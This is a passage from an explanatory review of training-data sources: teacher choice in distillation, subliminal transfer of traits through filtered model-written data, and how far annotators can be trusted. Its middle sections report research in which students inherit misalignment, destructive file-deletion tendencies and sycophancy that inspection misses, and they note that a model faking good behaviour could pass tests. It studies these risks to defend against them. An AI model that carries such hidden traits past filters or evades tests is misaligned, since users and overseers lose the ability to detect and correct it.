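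Some of the reversals may be noise. When Xu and colleagues trained one of the small students on four samples of the instructions, its score ranged from 12.5 to 13.4. For four of the five small students, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was a better teacher than the 405-billion one, but never by more than about 0.7 points. Gemma 2 9B was also a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for four of the five, usually by a larger margin. The largest Qwen2.5 model was the best Qwen2.5 teacher for four of the five students.

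GPT-4 did worst in a separate comparison of seven teachers. The student averaged 5.7 when trained on GPT-4's answers and 16.2 when trained on those of Qwen2.5 72B. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were shorter than the kind the judge scores highly. If so, the result reflects how the benchmarks measure quality as much as how well GPT-4 teaches.

### Measuring the fit

Xu and colleagues explain the paradox by compatibility, comparing a large teacher's answers to a college textbook given to a child in primary school. To measure it, they use the student's loss on the teacher's responses before training, which is high when the student finds them hard to predict. Their compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR) is

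CAR = average reward / (1 + β × average loss)

The average reward is a reward model's mean score for the teacher's responses, and β, which they set to 3, controls how much a poor fit lowers CAR. If teacher A has a reward of 10 and a loss of 1, its CAR is 10 / 4 = 2.5. If teacher B has a reward of 8 and a loss of 0.6, its CAR is 8 / 2.8 ≈ 2.9, so B is the better choice despite its lower reward.

CAR predicted the ranking of teachers with an average correlation of 0.89, but the reward alone reached 0.87. With a weaker reward model, both figures were 0.80. Compatibility therefore added very little, and the choice of reward model mattered much more. On these chat benchmarks, teachers whose responses scored well usually taught well.

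The pattern was less reliable within families. Average reward rose with size in all but one family, while students' results often didn't.

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the choice of teacher made much more difference than the choice among one teacher's responses. They had Gemma 2 9B answer each instruction five times. A small student scored 13.9 when trained on the highest-rated answers, 13.8 on ordinary samples and 12.0 on the lowest-rated ones. With different teachers, the same student's score ranged from about 1.5 to 15. The source seems to be much more informative for chat than it was for the terminal agents.

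Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, found a weaker link in mathematics between a model's strength and how well it teaches. Eleven teacher models wrote out their reasoning on 5,000 problems, and five student models trained on each teacher's set. The rank correlation between a teacher's score and its student's was 0.49 for the largest student (14 billion parameters) and about zero for the smallest (3 billion). A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was a better teacher than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 for four of the five students.

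Yang and colleagues also found that a low loss isn't always good. One student had the lowest loss on the responses of a model called Magistral Small but learned more from those of Qwen3 8B, on which its loss was higher. Text that a student already finds likely may have little to teach it. They therefore propose a different measure:

rank-surprisal ratio = average rank of the tokens / average surprisal of the tokens

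The ratio divides a token's rank, which is its place in the student's list of likely next tokens, by its surprisal, which is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A lower ratio is better. A token with probability 0.1 that ranks second has a ratio of 2 / 2.3 = 0.9, while one with probability 0.001 that ranks fiftieth has a ratio of 50 / 6.9 = 7.2. The measure favors text that the student is unlikely to write but whose tokens still rank high among its predictions. Its correlation with students' results averaged 0.86 in absolute value, even though it doesn't check whether the responses are correct.

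In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that better-rated solutions can teach small models less. They compared solutions by GPT-5.2 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model's own correct solutions to the same 34,000 problems. GPT-5.2's solutions had a higher average reward, but the small model averaged 30.0 after training on them and 37.1 after training on its own.

Two features of the experiment limit this conclusion. Those scores come from a variant of SFT that gives less weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability, which would tend to reduce what it learns from the unfamiliar parts of GPT-5.2's solutions. With ordinary SFT, GPT-5.2's solutions did slightly better, at 23.3 against 22.7. The experiment also used only problems that the small model had solved, about a third of the original set, and so excluded the problems where a strong teacher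 may help most.

### Teachers in pretraining

A teacher can also help during pretraining without generating any text. In logit distillation, the student trains on existing documents and learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token.

*Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, compares two teachers for logit distillation in pretraining. Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, produced a better 14-billion-parameter student than the larger and much stronger Mistral Medium 3 did. In post-training, which also used logit distillation, the students benefited from the stronger teacher. The preference-trained version of Medium 3 was also a much better teacher than the version trained only with SFT.

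The pretraining result may depend on how Mistral made the students. It created the 14-billion-parameter student by removing parts of Mistral Small 3.1, one of the two teachers. That could explain why the student learned more easily from that teacher in pretraining, but not why the advantage disappeared in post-training, unless the two models had become less alike by then.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, avoided this complication by training their models from scratch. They made 24 teachers, with 0.7 billion to 8 billion parameters and 10 billion to 300 billion tokens of training, and used each to help train a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The student's gains generally grew with the teacher's strength, then leveled off or shrank. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student raised the student's average accuracy by 4.3 percent,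 while the largest raised it by 2.8 percent. Even a teacher that was smaller than the student and trained on less text raised the student's accuracy by 1.3 percent.

These are percentages of a score of about 40, so the same-size teacher leads the largest by only about 0.6 points. Lu and Liu also tried six settings for each teacher and reported the best, which tends to make small gains look larger. The leveling off is better supported than the exact order of the strongest teachers.

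### Why the results differ

Geng and colleagues found a much simpler pattern for SFT. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on responses from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, and its average score on 11 benchmarks rose steadily with the strength of the teacher. Only teachers stronger than the student improved its performance.

Whether the teachers belong to the same model family explains part of the difference. Geng and colleagues compared models from one family, which probably have similar styles, while most of the surprising results involve teachers from different families. But in Yang and colleagues' study, four of the five students did steadily worse as the teacher grew from 4 to 30 to 235 billion parameters, even though these teachers all came from one line of Qwen3 models.

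The range of teacher strength may matter more. Those three Qwen3 models scored between 87 and 92 on the mathematics tests, so differences in style or length could easily outweigh the small difference in strength. Geng and colleagues' teachers ranged from far below the student to well above it. Benchmark rank may therefore be useful for ruling out weak teachers but a poor guide for choosing among strong ones.

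The student's earlier training could also matter. Geng and colleagues' student had already been through SFT, while Xu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both started from base models. A student that has already learned to follow instructions may handle an unfamiliar style better. None of these experiments varied this training while keeping the teachers and tests the same, so this is a guess.

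Training after SFT can reduce the differences between students of different teachers. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, produced the weakest student (19.7), while a mid-ranked Qwen model produced the best (22.8). A third teacher's student scored 19.8, but after reinforcement learning it reached 24.5, almost level with the best student's 24.6. On a related benchmark, those two students still differed widely, scoring 9.1 and 13.8.

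The best teacher can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) assigns each prompt to the teacher expected to suit the student best. Small teachers often suited small students better, but Qwen2.5 72B received a large share of the prompts for every student. Models that write long reasoning were rarely the best choice, though the students needed them for some complex prompts.

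A developer can test teachers directly before generating a full dataset. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) had each candidate teacher answer the same 1,000 mathematics questions, then trained a copy of the student on each set of answers and compared the results. It also tried to predict the results from the student's loss on the first 100 tokens of a teacher's response, but this worked only when the teacher began by restating the problem. A small trial measures only what its benchmark covers and could miss unintended traits that the student picks up from its teacher.

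## Traits that pass through harmless-looking examples

A student can also pick up unwanted traits that reading the teacher's responses may not reveal. A developer commits the individualistic fallacy by concluding that a set is safe because they checked every response and found nothing wrong. In several recent experiments, facts about the source predicted what a student would learn when inspecting the examples didn't.

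### A preference learned from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found the effect with lists of numbers. Their main experiment has four steps:

1. Tell a model in its system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers.
3. Discard every reply that isn't a list of numbers in the required format.
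4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining replies, without the owl instruction, and ask it about its favorite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. As a control, Cloud and colleagues trained another student on numbers that the same model wrote without the owl instruction. The student trained on the owl-loving model's numbers chose owls more often than this control did, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the result.

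The results were similar for other animals and for trees, and when the examples were computer code or written reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers trained the teacher on insecure code, which made it misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. They then trained the student only on the teacher's reasoning that looked harmless and led to correct answers, but the student still became misaligned.

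Cloud and colleagues also looked for the traits in the data. They asked AI judges to classify examples, put sample data in a model's prompt for it to learn from, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits.

### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues prove that if the student and the teacher start with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a single small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher.

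A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its output on number sequences is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. The student starts with both weights at 0, and the teacher is a copy with b raised to 1, so the teacher's output on number sequences is 1. Training the student to match this output raises both weights equally, until each is 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although it trained only on numbers. If the preference depended instead on a weight that had no effect on number sequences, the same training would leave it unchanged.

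The theorem covers a single training step, so it doesn't establish how much of a trait will pass in a full training run, but it fits the experiments. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a system prompt about owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly the same direction whatever the question, and that the student learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. For four animals, adding the corresponding shift directly to the original model never made it name the animal, and those preferences didn't pass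 to students either.

### Paraphrases that contradict the preference

Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 ordinary sentences that had nothing to do with animals. They kept only paraphrases that didn't mention the animal and that an AI judge rated almost perfectly faithful or better. They trained a student on 10,000 of these and compared it with a student trained on paraphrases from the same model without the instruction.

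In a second experiment, the teacher paraphrased hostile sentences about its favorite animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The table shows how many percentage points more often the animal-lover's student named that animal as its favorite.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences attacking the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
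| Owl | +3.6 (could be chance) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

Someone who read the attacks on dolphins would expect training on them to make a student like dolphins less. Repeated mention of dolphins doesn't explain the increase, because the control student was trained on paraphrases of the same attacks and named dolphins 34.4 percent of the time, close to the original model's 31.8 percent. Some subtle cues may have survived the filter. A second AI judge rejected 1 or 2 percent of the accepted paraphrases, and no person checked a full sample for accuracy.

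A student may sometimes pick up a teacher's topic without the teacher's attitude toward it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named cats in 42 percent of answers and students of the cat-haters in 39 percent. The original model named cats in 8 percent. The attitude mattered much more for the color crimson, which students named as their favorite in 65 percent of answers if their teacher loved it and 3 percent if their teacher hated it. All of Gisler and colleagues' animal teachers loved their animals, so their experiment can't distinguish a love of dolphins from a tendency to mention them.

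### A fragile effect

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, make the strongest case against worrying about these results. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights fixed and training a small add-on. In the open models they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 19.9 percent with a different one.

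This is good evidence that traits don't always pass when a developer trains on model-written text. But many developers use LoRA, and some of Cloud and colleagues' most consistent results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues couldn't test their explanation there.

A dataset can also contain a trait that a particular student fails to learn. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a test for whole datasets, which searches for a system prompt that would make the original model most likely to write the data. On number datasets generated by teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the resulting prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The test also identified the animal in datasets that had barely changed two Llama students.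 When Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to those students' system prompts during training and testing, the students began to pick up the preference. A dataset may therefore be harmless with one training method but not with another.

Testing a whole dataset can detect a trait that inspecting examples one at a time misses, because the test adds up very weak evidence. Suppose that examples from an owl-loving teacher score 0.01 on average on a measure of owl-liking, with a standard deviation of 1. A single example then scores above zero 50.4 percent of the time. The total for 100,000 independent examples averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 316, so it is almost always positive.

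### Exceptions to the shared base model

Some traits do pass between unrelated models. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking text to pass on positive sentiment toward subjects including the United Kingdom and Ronald Reagan. Gisler and colleagues point out that some associations with the subject remained in that text after filtering, so a careful reader might have found them.

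Training on another model's answers can also change how a model identifies itself. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, Zhong (2026) trained Olmo 3 32B on answers by GPT-4o. The trained model identified itself as a GPT model 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 45.5 percent after training on human-written answers.

Hu and colleagues made preference data with a similar effect without writing any new responses. For each of 740,000 existing pairs, they measured how much a system prompt calling for extreme flattery increased a small model's preference for the chosen response. They kept 25,000 pairs with some of the largest increases relative to length. DPO on those pairs made models from other families more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please the user at the expense of the truth. The responses came from the same sources as before, so the trait must have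 come from the selection.

### A filter that hides a bad teacher

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a more dangerous trait. They trained a Llama model to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained student models on the rest.

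They tested the students on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of trials, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. The students' rate ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent across three training runs. In a control, the teacher had learned reversible actions, such as archiving, from the same tasks in the same format. Its students chose a destructive action first in 6.9 percent of trials, so the format of the plans explains only a small part of the increase. The effect was smaller when a Llama model taught a Qwen model. The rate rose from 16.2 percent before training to 25.5 percent after, and in one of the three runs it fell.

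An AI judge checked the filtered plans for signs of destructive intent and removed one out of 1,200. Training without that plan didn't reduce the effect.

The filter discarded between 39 and 84 percent of the deletion-prone teacher's plans, but less than 1 percent of the control teachers' plans. Dang and colleagues suggest that the selection of surviving tasks may carry the trait. This can't be the only explanation, because the trait also passed between larger models when the filter kept most of the data. The high discard rate is still a sign of a problem with the teacher. A developer who examined only the surviving plans wouldn't see that the teacher kept bringing up deletion on tasks that didn't call for it.

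### Sycophancy in Olmo 3

Researchers had deliberately given most of these teachers their traits. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in data used to train a real model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. Its DPO data combined 125,000 pairs labeled by model size, 125,000 pairs labeled by a GPT judge and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations.

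To measure sycophancy, they asked a model a multiple-choice question, objected to its answer and let it answer again. They used 1,000 questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, and 11 objections that didn't propose another answer, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of exchanges in which the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

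| Olmo 3 7B after | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| SFT | 12% |
| SFT, then DPO on all the pairs | 32% |
| SFT, then DPO on the GPT-judged pairs only | 21% |
| SFT, then DPO on the size-labeled pairs only | 35% |
| SFT, then DPO on the size-labeled pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |

The study's detailed results give 38 percent instead of 35 for the size-labeled pairs. By either figure, the model trained on those pairs gave in about 60 times as often as the one trained with reversed labels, though both trained on the same responses. Reversing the labels isn't a practical fix, because it taught the model to prefer a much weaker model's responses. The reversed-label model's accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56 to 39 percent, partly because it more often ran out of space before naming an option.

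The pairs contained no obvious examples of the behavior. A user corrected a fact in only 11 of them, and in those the model had no correct answer to abandon. An AI judge found agreement with the user's opinion in 5.9 percent of chosen responses and 6.4 percent of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6 percent of the time. Someone who examined the pairs one by one could reasonably have expected them to reduce sycophancy.

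### Predicting sycophancy from the two teachers

The larger teacher, Qwen3 32B, had a sycophantic agreement rate of 13.6 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for the smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues argue that the student learned this difference through DPO, along with the intended difference in quality.

DPO in effect gives each response a reward that depends on the logarithm of how much training has changed its probability. If model C wrote every chosen response and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

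reward = ln( probability that C writes the response / probability that R writes it )

This reward is high for anything that C does more often than R, including giving in to a user who objects. The natural predictor of the student's sycophancy is therefore

predictor = ln( C's sycophantic agreement rate / R's sycophantic agreement rate )

For the two Qwen3 models, the ratio is about 22.5 and its logarithm is 3.1. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students, each on responses from a different pairing of teachers from one model family. The predictor accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). They used this correlation across datasets only to predict the effects of whole datasets, so it involves no ecological fallacy.

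| Chosen over rejected | Teachers' rates | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 6.7%, 0.6% | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7%, 5.3% | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

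The OLMo 2 rows suggest that size alone isn't the cause. The smaller OLMo 2 model was more sycophantic, and the student's sycophancy rate rose only when the smaller model's responses were the chosen ones. But the two rows for Qwen3 4B and 14B contradict this pattern. The 14B model was slightly less sycophantic than the 4B model, yet choosing its responses roughly doubled the student's rate. Some other difference between stronger and weaker models must also matter. The 15 pairings reuse only nine teachers, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

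The comparison between responses also matters. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate to 21 percent, while six other methods that contrast good and bad responses raised it at least as much as DPO did.

### Why filtering hardly helped

Blank and colleagues tried to find and remove the training pairs responsible for the behavior. They recorded how DPO had changed the model's internal activity when users objected to its answers, then ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between their chosen and rejected responses matched that change. Removing as many as 60,000 of the top-ranked pairs barely reduced how often the behavior occurred. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63 percent.

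Training on random subsets of the size-labeled pairs helps explain this. The rate was 14 percent with 10,000 pairs, 27 percent with 50,000 and 31 percent with 75,000. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had been labeled by size, 65,000 of that kind would remain, enough to raise the rate to nearly 30 percent if they were typical. The effect seems to be spread across the whole set, so removing the top-ranked pairs works less well than it would if a few pairs caused most of it.

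### What judging the pairs did achieve

The GPT-judged pairs raised the sycophancy rate by about 9 points, less than half the increase from the full data. The rate for Tülu 3 8B, whose developers used only judged pairs, fell from 11 to 7 percent during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses in those pairs with size-labeled ones from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the rate rose to 27 percent.

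Judging pairs one by one may therefore provide some protection even though inspection can't find the trait. But the judged responses also came from many models, which made a large, consistent difference in sycophancy less likely. Blank and colleagues favor this explanation, and when they average the rates of all the models involved, the judged Olmo 3 pairs fit their regression. Having a judge relabel responses from only Qwen3 32B and 0.6B would distinguish between the two explanations.

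The results cover models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from two projects, and one kind of sycophancy. They also depend heavily on how sycophancy is tested. When the user proposed a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 switched 97.5 percent of the time before DPO and 96.7 percent afterward. Someone who tested only with these objections would have concluded that DPO had no effect on sycophancy.

### Provenance records and tests of the teacher

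Provenance is the record of where an example came from. For model-written data, it would usefully include the teacher's exact version, base model, system prompt and any further training. A developer could then avoid a teacher with the same base model as the student, which would prevent many of the effects in this section. If a teacher was later found to have a problem, the developer could find every dataset it had helped to write. Gisler and colleagues suggest that such records, together with direct tests of the teacher, may still work when filtering fails.

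The record should include the model's system prompt as well as its name, because an owl-loving GPT-4.1 nano and an ordinary one differ only in their system prompts. It should also describe how developers selected the data and how much they discarded. The flattery pairs had their effect because of how they were selected, and most of the deletion-prone teacher's plans were discarded in two of three runs.

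It should also name any AI judge. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write invented words or numbers and trained them only on scores from a judge that preferred a certain animal. The student's preference shifted measurably toward the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings, but the shifts were tiny, and they detected none when the judge came from a different model family.

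A text's style can't replace a missing record of which model wrote it. In *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, student models learned from text written by models that were imitating other models. The students picked up the imitated model's style, but their outputs about which model they were leaned toward the one that had written the text.

A record also can't reveal a trait that nobody has looked for, so developers need to test the teachers too. Testing only the teacher that writes the chosen responses could mislead them. Qwen3 32B would look fairly safe, because its rate of 13.6 percent is less than a third of OLMo 2 7B's. The problem appears only when it is compared with Qwen3 0.6B. Even a test of both teachers covers only the behavior it measures, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can acquire traits related to the teacher's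 own. Cloud and colleagues also warn that a model that fakes good behavior might pass such tests and still transmit its real tendencies.

Testing the student is more direct, but a small trial may not be enough. Olmo 3's sycophantic agreement rate rose by less than 2 points with 10,000 of the size-labeled pairs, which a developer could dismiss, but by about 20 points with 100,000.

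## Annotators trusted by group, record or expertise

People who label data are sources too. Developers rarely recheck every label, so they rely on what they know about the annotator, such as demographic group, track record or professional qualifications.

### Demographic groups

Annotators often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, and some of the disagreement is related to which groups they belong to. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings from members of the group that a comment targeted with ratings from outsiders and found significant differences. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

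Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps predict one person's labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 Americans gave to comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They adapted a design from *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), in which a shared language model reads the comment and a separate final layer for each annotator predicts that person's label. They added a layer for each demographic group, such as everyone aged 25 to 34, between the two. Extra layers might improve predictions even if group membership had no bearing on the labels, so they also trained a control model with the annotators shuffled among groups of the same sizes. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for some of the groups.

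| Annotators | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Aged 35–44 | 64.50 | 64.94 | 65.24 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the results for education and sexual orientation were similar. But the model already had about 17 training labels from each annotator and, as with shrinkage, the group average adds less when more is known about the individual. The result therefore doesn't show whether demographics help when the model has no labels from a person.

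In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this with a larger language model, Llama 3 8B, on five tasks, including rating how polite or offensive a text is. For annotators who also appeared in the training data, adding their age, gender, race and education to the text improved predictions a little. Adding an ID number for each annotator improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID didn't improve them further. For new annotators, demographics hardly helped.

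The small gain for familiar annotators came mostly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as an ID number would. There was no consistent gain for the most common combinations.

Other studies have found that demographics do help. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, used the same toxicity data as the 2023 study but combined more attributes, such as education, political ideology and income. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.645, against 0.543 for a model with a separate output for each annotator. They argue that 20 or so labels per person are too few to train separate outputs, which might also explain the 2023 result. However, they split the data by comment, and their figures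 imply that at least 1,765 of the 2,656 annotators in the test set were also in the training set, so a detailed profile could again have identified individual annotators. The advantage also shrank with a different text encoder. In that test, the best demographic model scored 0.645 and a model given only the text scored 0.613.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. Its model sends each input to different subnetworks depending on the annotator's demographics. On the full toxicity dataset, where only 40 percent of annotators overlapped between training and test data, it outperformed every comparison model for every demographic group. It did worse on a safety dataset in which demographics predicted little. The model also learns about individual annotators and has a different structure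 from the comparison models, so demographics may not explain all of the improvement.

A few of an annotator's past judgments seem to predict a new one better than a profile does. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts on other people's behavior from what the users had written about themselves. Demographic statements were the most useful of these self-descriptions, but five of the user's own comments on similar matters predicted the verdict better. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only annotator characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in all three splits of the data were attitudes to the particular post, such as whether it should be removed, and asking about those is close to asking for the label itself.

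A developer who wants to know how women rate a set of comments on average still has to recruit women, but can't use that average as the rating of each woman who never saw the comments.

### Approval rates

Crowdsourcing platforms keep a record for each worker. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the customer approves or rejects each piece of work, and a worker's approval rate is the share of their work that was approved. Customers can restrict a task to workers whose approval rate is above a threshold, often 95 percent.

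In 2014 Eyal Peer, Joachim Vosgerau and Alessandro Acquisti found that workers with approval rates above 95 percent rarely failed attention checks (questions that anyone who reads them can answer) and gave better data than workers with lower rates. In the higher-rated group, those who had completed more tasks did best. Adding attention checks improved the data only for workers with low approval rates, and only in some cases. The researchers concluded that a good record was enough by itself to get good data.

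An approval rate measures how often customers accepted a worker's tasks, which doesn't always reflect the quality of the work, because a customer may approve everything without looking. The rate also changes slowly. A worker who has done 10,000 tasks, all approved, could have the next 500 rejected and still be at 95.2 percent.

Language models have made an annotator's record harder to interpret. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West had Mechanical Turk workers summarize research abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. In later experiments, asking workers not to use one and making it harder to copy and paste cut use by about half. Attention checks no longer help much against a determined cheat, since an AI agent that the political scientist Sean Westwood built in 2025 passed 99.8 percent of them.

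A worker who submits an AI model's answers may keep a high approval rate, because the answers are often good. Veselovsky and colleagues found that the summaries written with AI were high-quality but similar to one another. A customer who judged them one at a time would probably have missed the similarity, which matters most if the customer is paying for human opinions.

### Estimating annotators and items together

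A developer can also work out each annotator's accuracy from the labels themselves, if several people label the same items. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, with medical examples in which several clinicians assess the same patient. It needs no answer key:

1. Guess each item's true label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate how often each annotator is right.
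3. Use those accuracies to recalculate the probability of each possible label for each item, so that better annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. An item with a 70 percent chance of being good counts as 0.7 of a good item and 0.3 of a bad one.

Suppose annotators A, B and C each label the same 1,000 responses as good or bad, and half the responses are good. Unknown to the developer, A is right 90 percent of the time, B 70 percent and C 60 percent, and their errors are independent. On average, all three will agree on 390 responses, C will be outvoted on 270, B on 190 and A on 150.

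Taking the majority vote as the truth gives first estimates of 85 percent for A, 81 for B and 73 for C. B and C look better than they are, partly because their own votes help to decide the majority. Now take a response on which both of them disagree with A. An annotator's odds of being right are accuracy / (1 − accuracy), so the odds in favor of B and C's label are

(0.81/0.19 × 0.73/0.27) / (0.85/0.15) ≈ 2.0

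B and C's label therefore has a 67 percent chance of being correct, and these 150 responses no longer count fully in their favor. Their estimated accuracies fall, so their shared label carries less weight in the next round. After many rounds the estimates settle at the true values of 90, 70 and 60 percent. The odds for B and C's label are then 3.5 to 9, so A is probably right.

| Who disagrees | Responses | Chance that A's label is right |
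|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 390 | 97% |
| C | 270 | 93% |
| B | 190 | 85% |
| B and C | 150 | 72% |

Majority vote gets 834 of the 1,000 labels right, and the final estimates get 900 right. Trusting A alone would also get 900 right, but it would give every label the same 90 percent chance of being correct. The other two annotators' labels show which of A's labels most need review.

The full method estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake. For example, an annotator might often approve bad responses but almost never reject good ones, so a rejection from that person should count for more than an approval.

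### Shared mistakes and hard items

The method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, on the assumption that annotators who make independent errors will agree mainly when they are right. Suppose instead that B and C both paste every response into the same AI model and submit its verdicts, which are right 70 percent of the time. B and C now always agree, while A, who is still right 90 percent of the time, agrees with them on 66 percent of the responses. The method will estimate that B and C are 100 percent accurate and that A is 66 percent accurate. Its final labels will all match the AI model's, including the 30 percent that are wrong.

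In *Fusing Data with Correlations*, Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues (2015) describe the same problem in programs that extract facts from web pages. They ran five programs on Barack Obama's Wikipedia page. Four wrongly reported that he had a "surgical operation" on May 1, 2011, and only one reported that he was a lawyer. Three of the programs used similar rules. Of the facts that all three reported, 60 percent were correct, about the same as for any one of them alone (57 to 67 percent), so their agreement did not make a fact more likely to be correct. Pochampally and colleagues propose measuring how accurate groups of sources are when they agree, as well as how accurate each source is. This requires some items with known answers, or another way to estimate those figures.

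Errors can also coincide without copying, because some items are harder than others. Suppose three annotators all label half the items correctly because they are easy, but each is right only 60 percent of the time on the other half. Each annotator's overall accuracy is 80 percent, but the method will estimate 86 percent, because everyone agrees on the easy items. When the annotators split two to one, it gives the majority's label an 86 percent chance of being right. The true figure is 60 percent, because only hard items produce a split. In 2009 Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published a version that also estimates each item's difficulty, but it needs enough labels per item.

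The method also assumes that every item has one true label. *Dealing with Disagreements* points out that many subjective tasks have no single right answer. If five annotators find a joke harmless and a sixth, who belongs to the group it mocks, finds it insulting, the method will tend to lower its estimate of the sixth annotator's accuracy. It will then give that person less weight on other items too.

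### Questions written by specialists

When an item is too hard for ordinary annotators, developers turn to specialists. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a test of 2,500 difficult questions that experts in many fields wrote for prizes. The test is a benchmark, but developers train models on similar questions, rewarding responses that match the answer key.

In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse used independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the answers and supported about 50 percent, while the other 20 percent depended on interpretation. FutureHouse's own figure for the contradicted answers was 29 percent.

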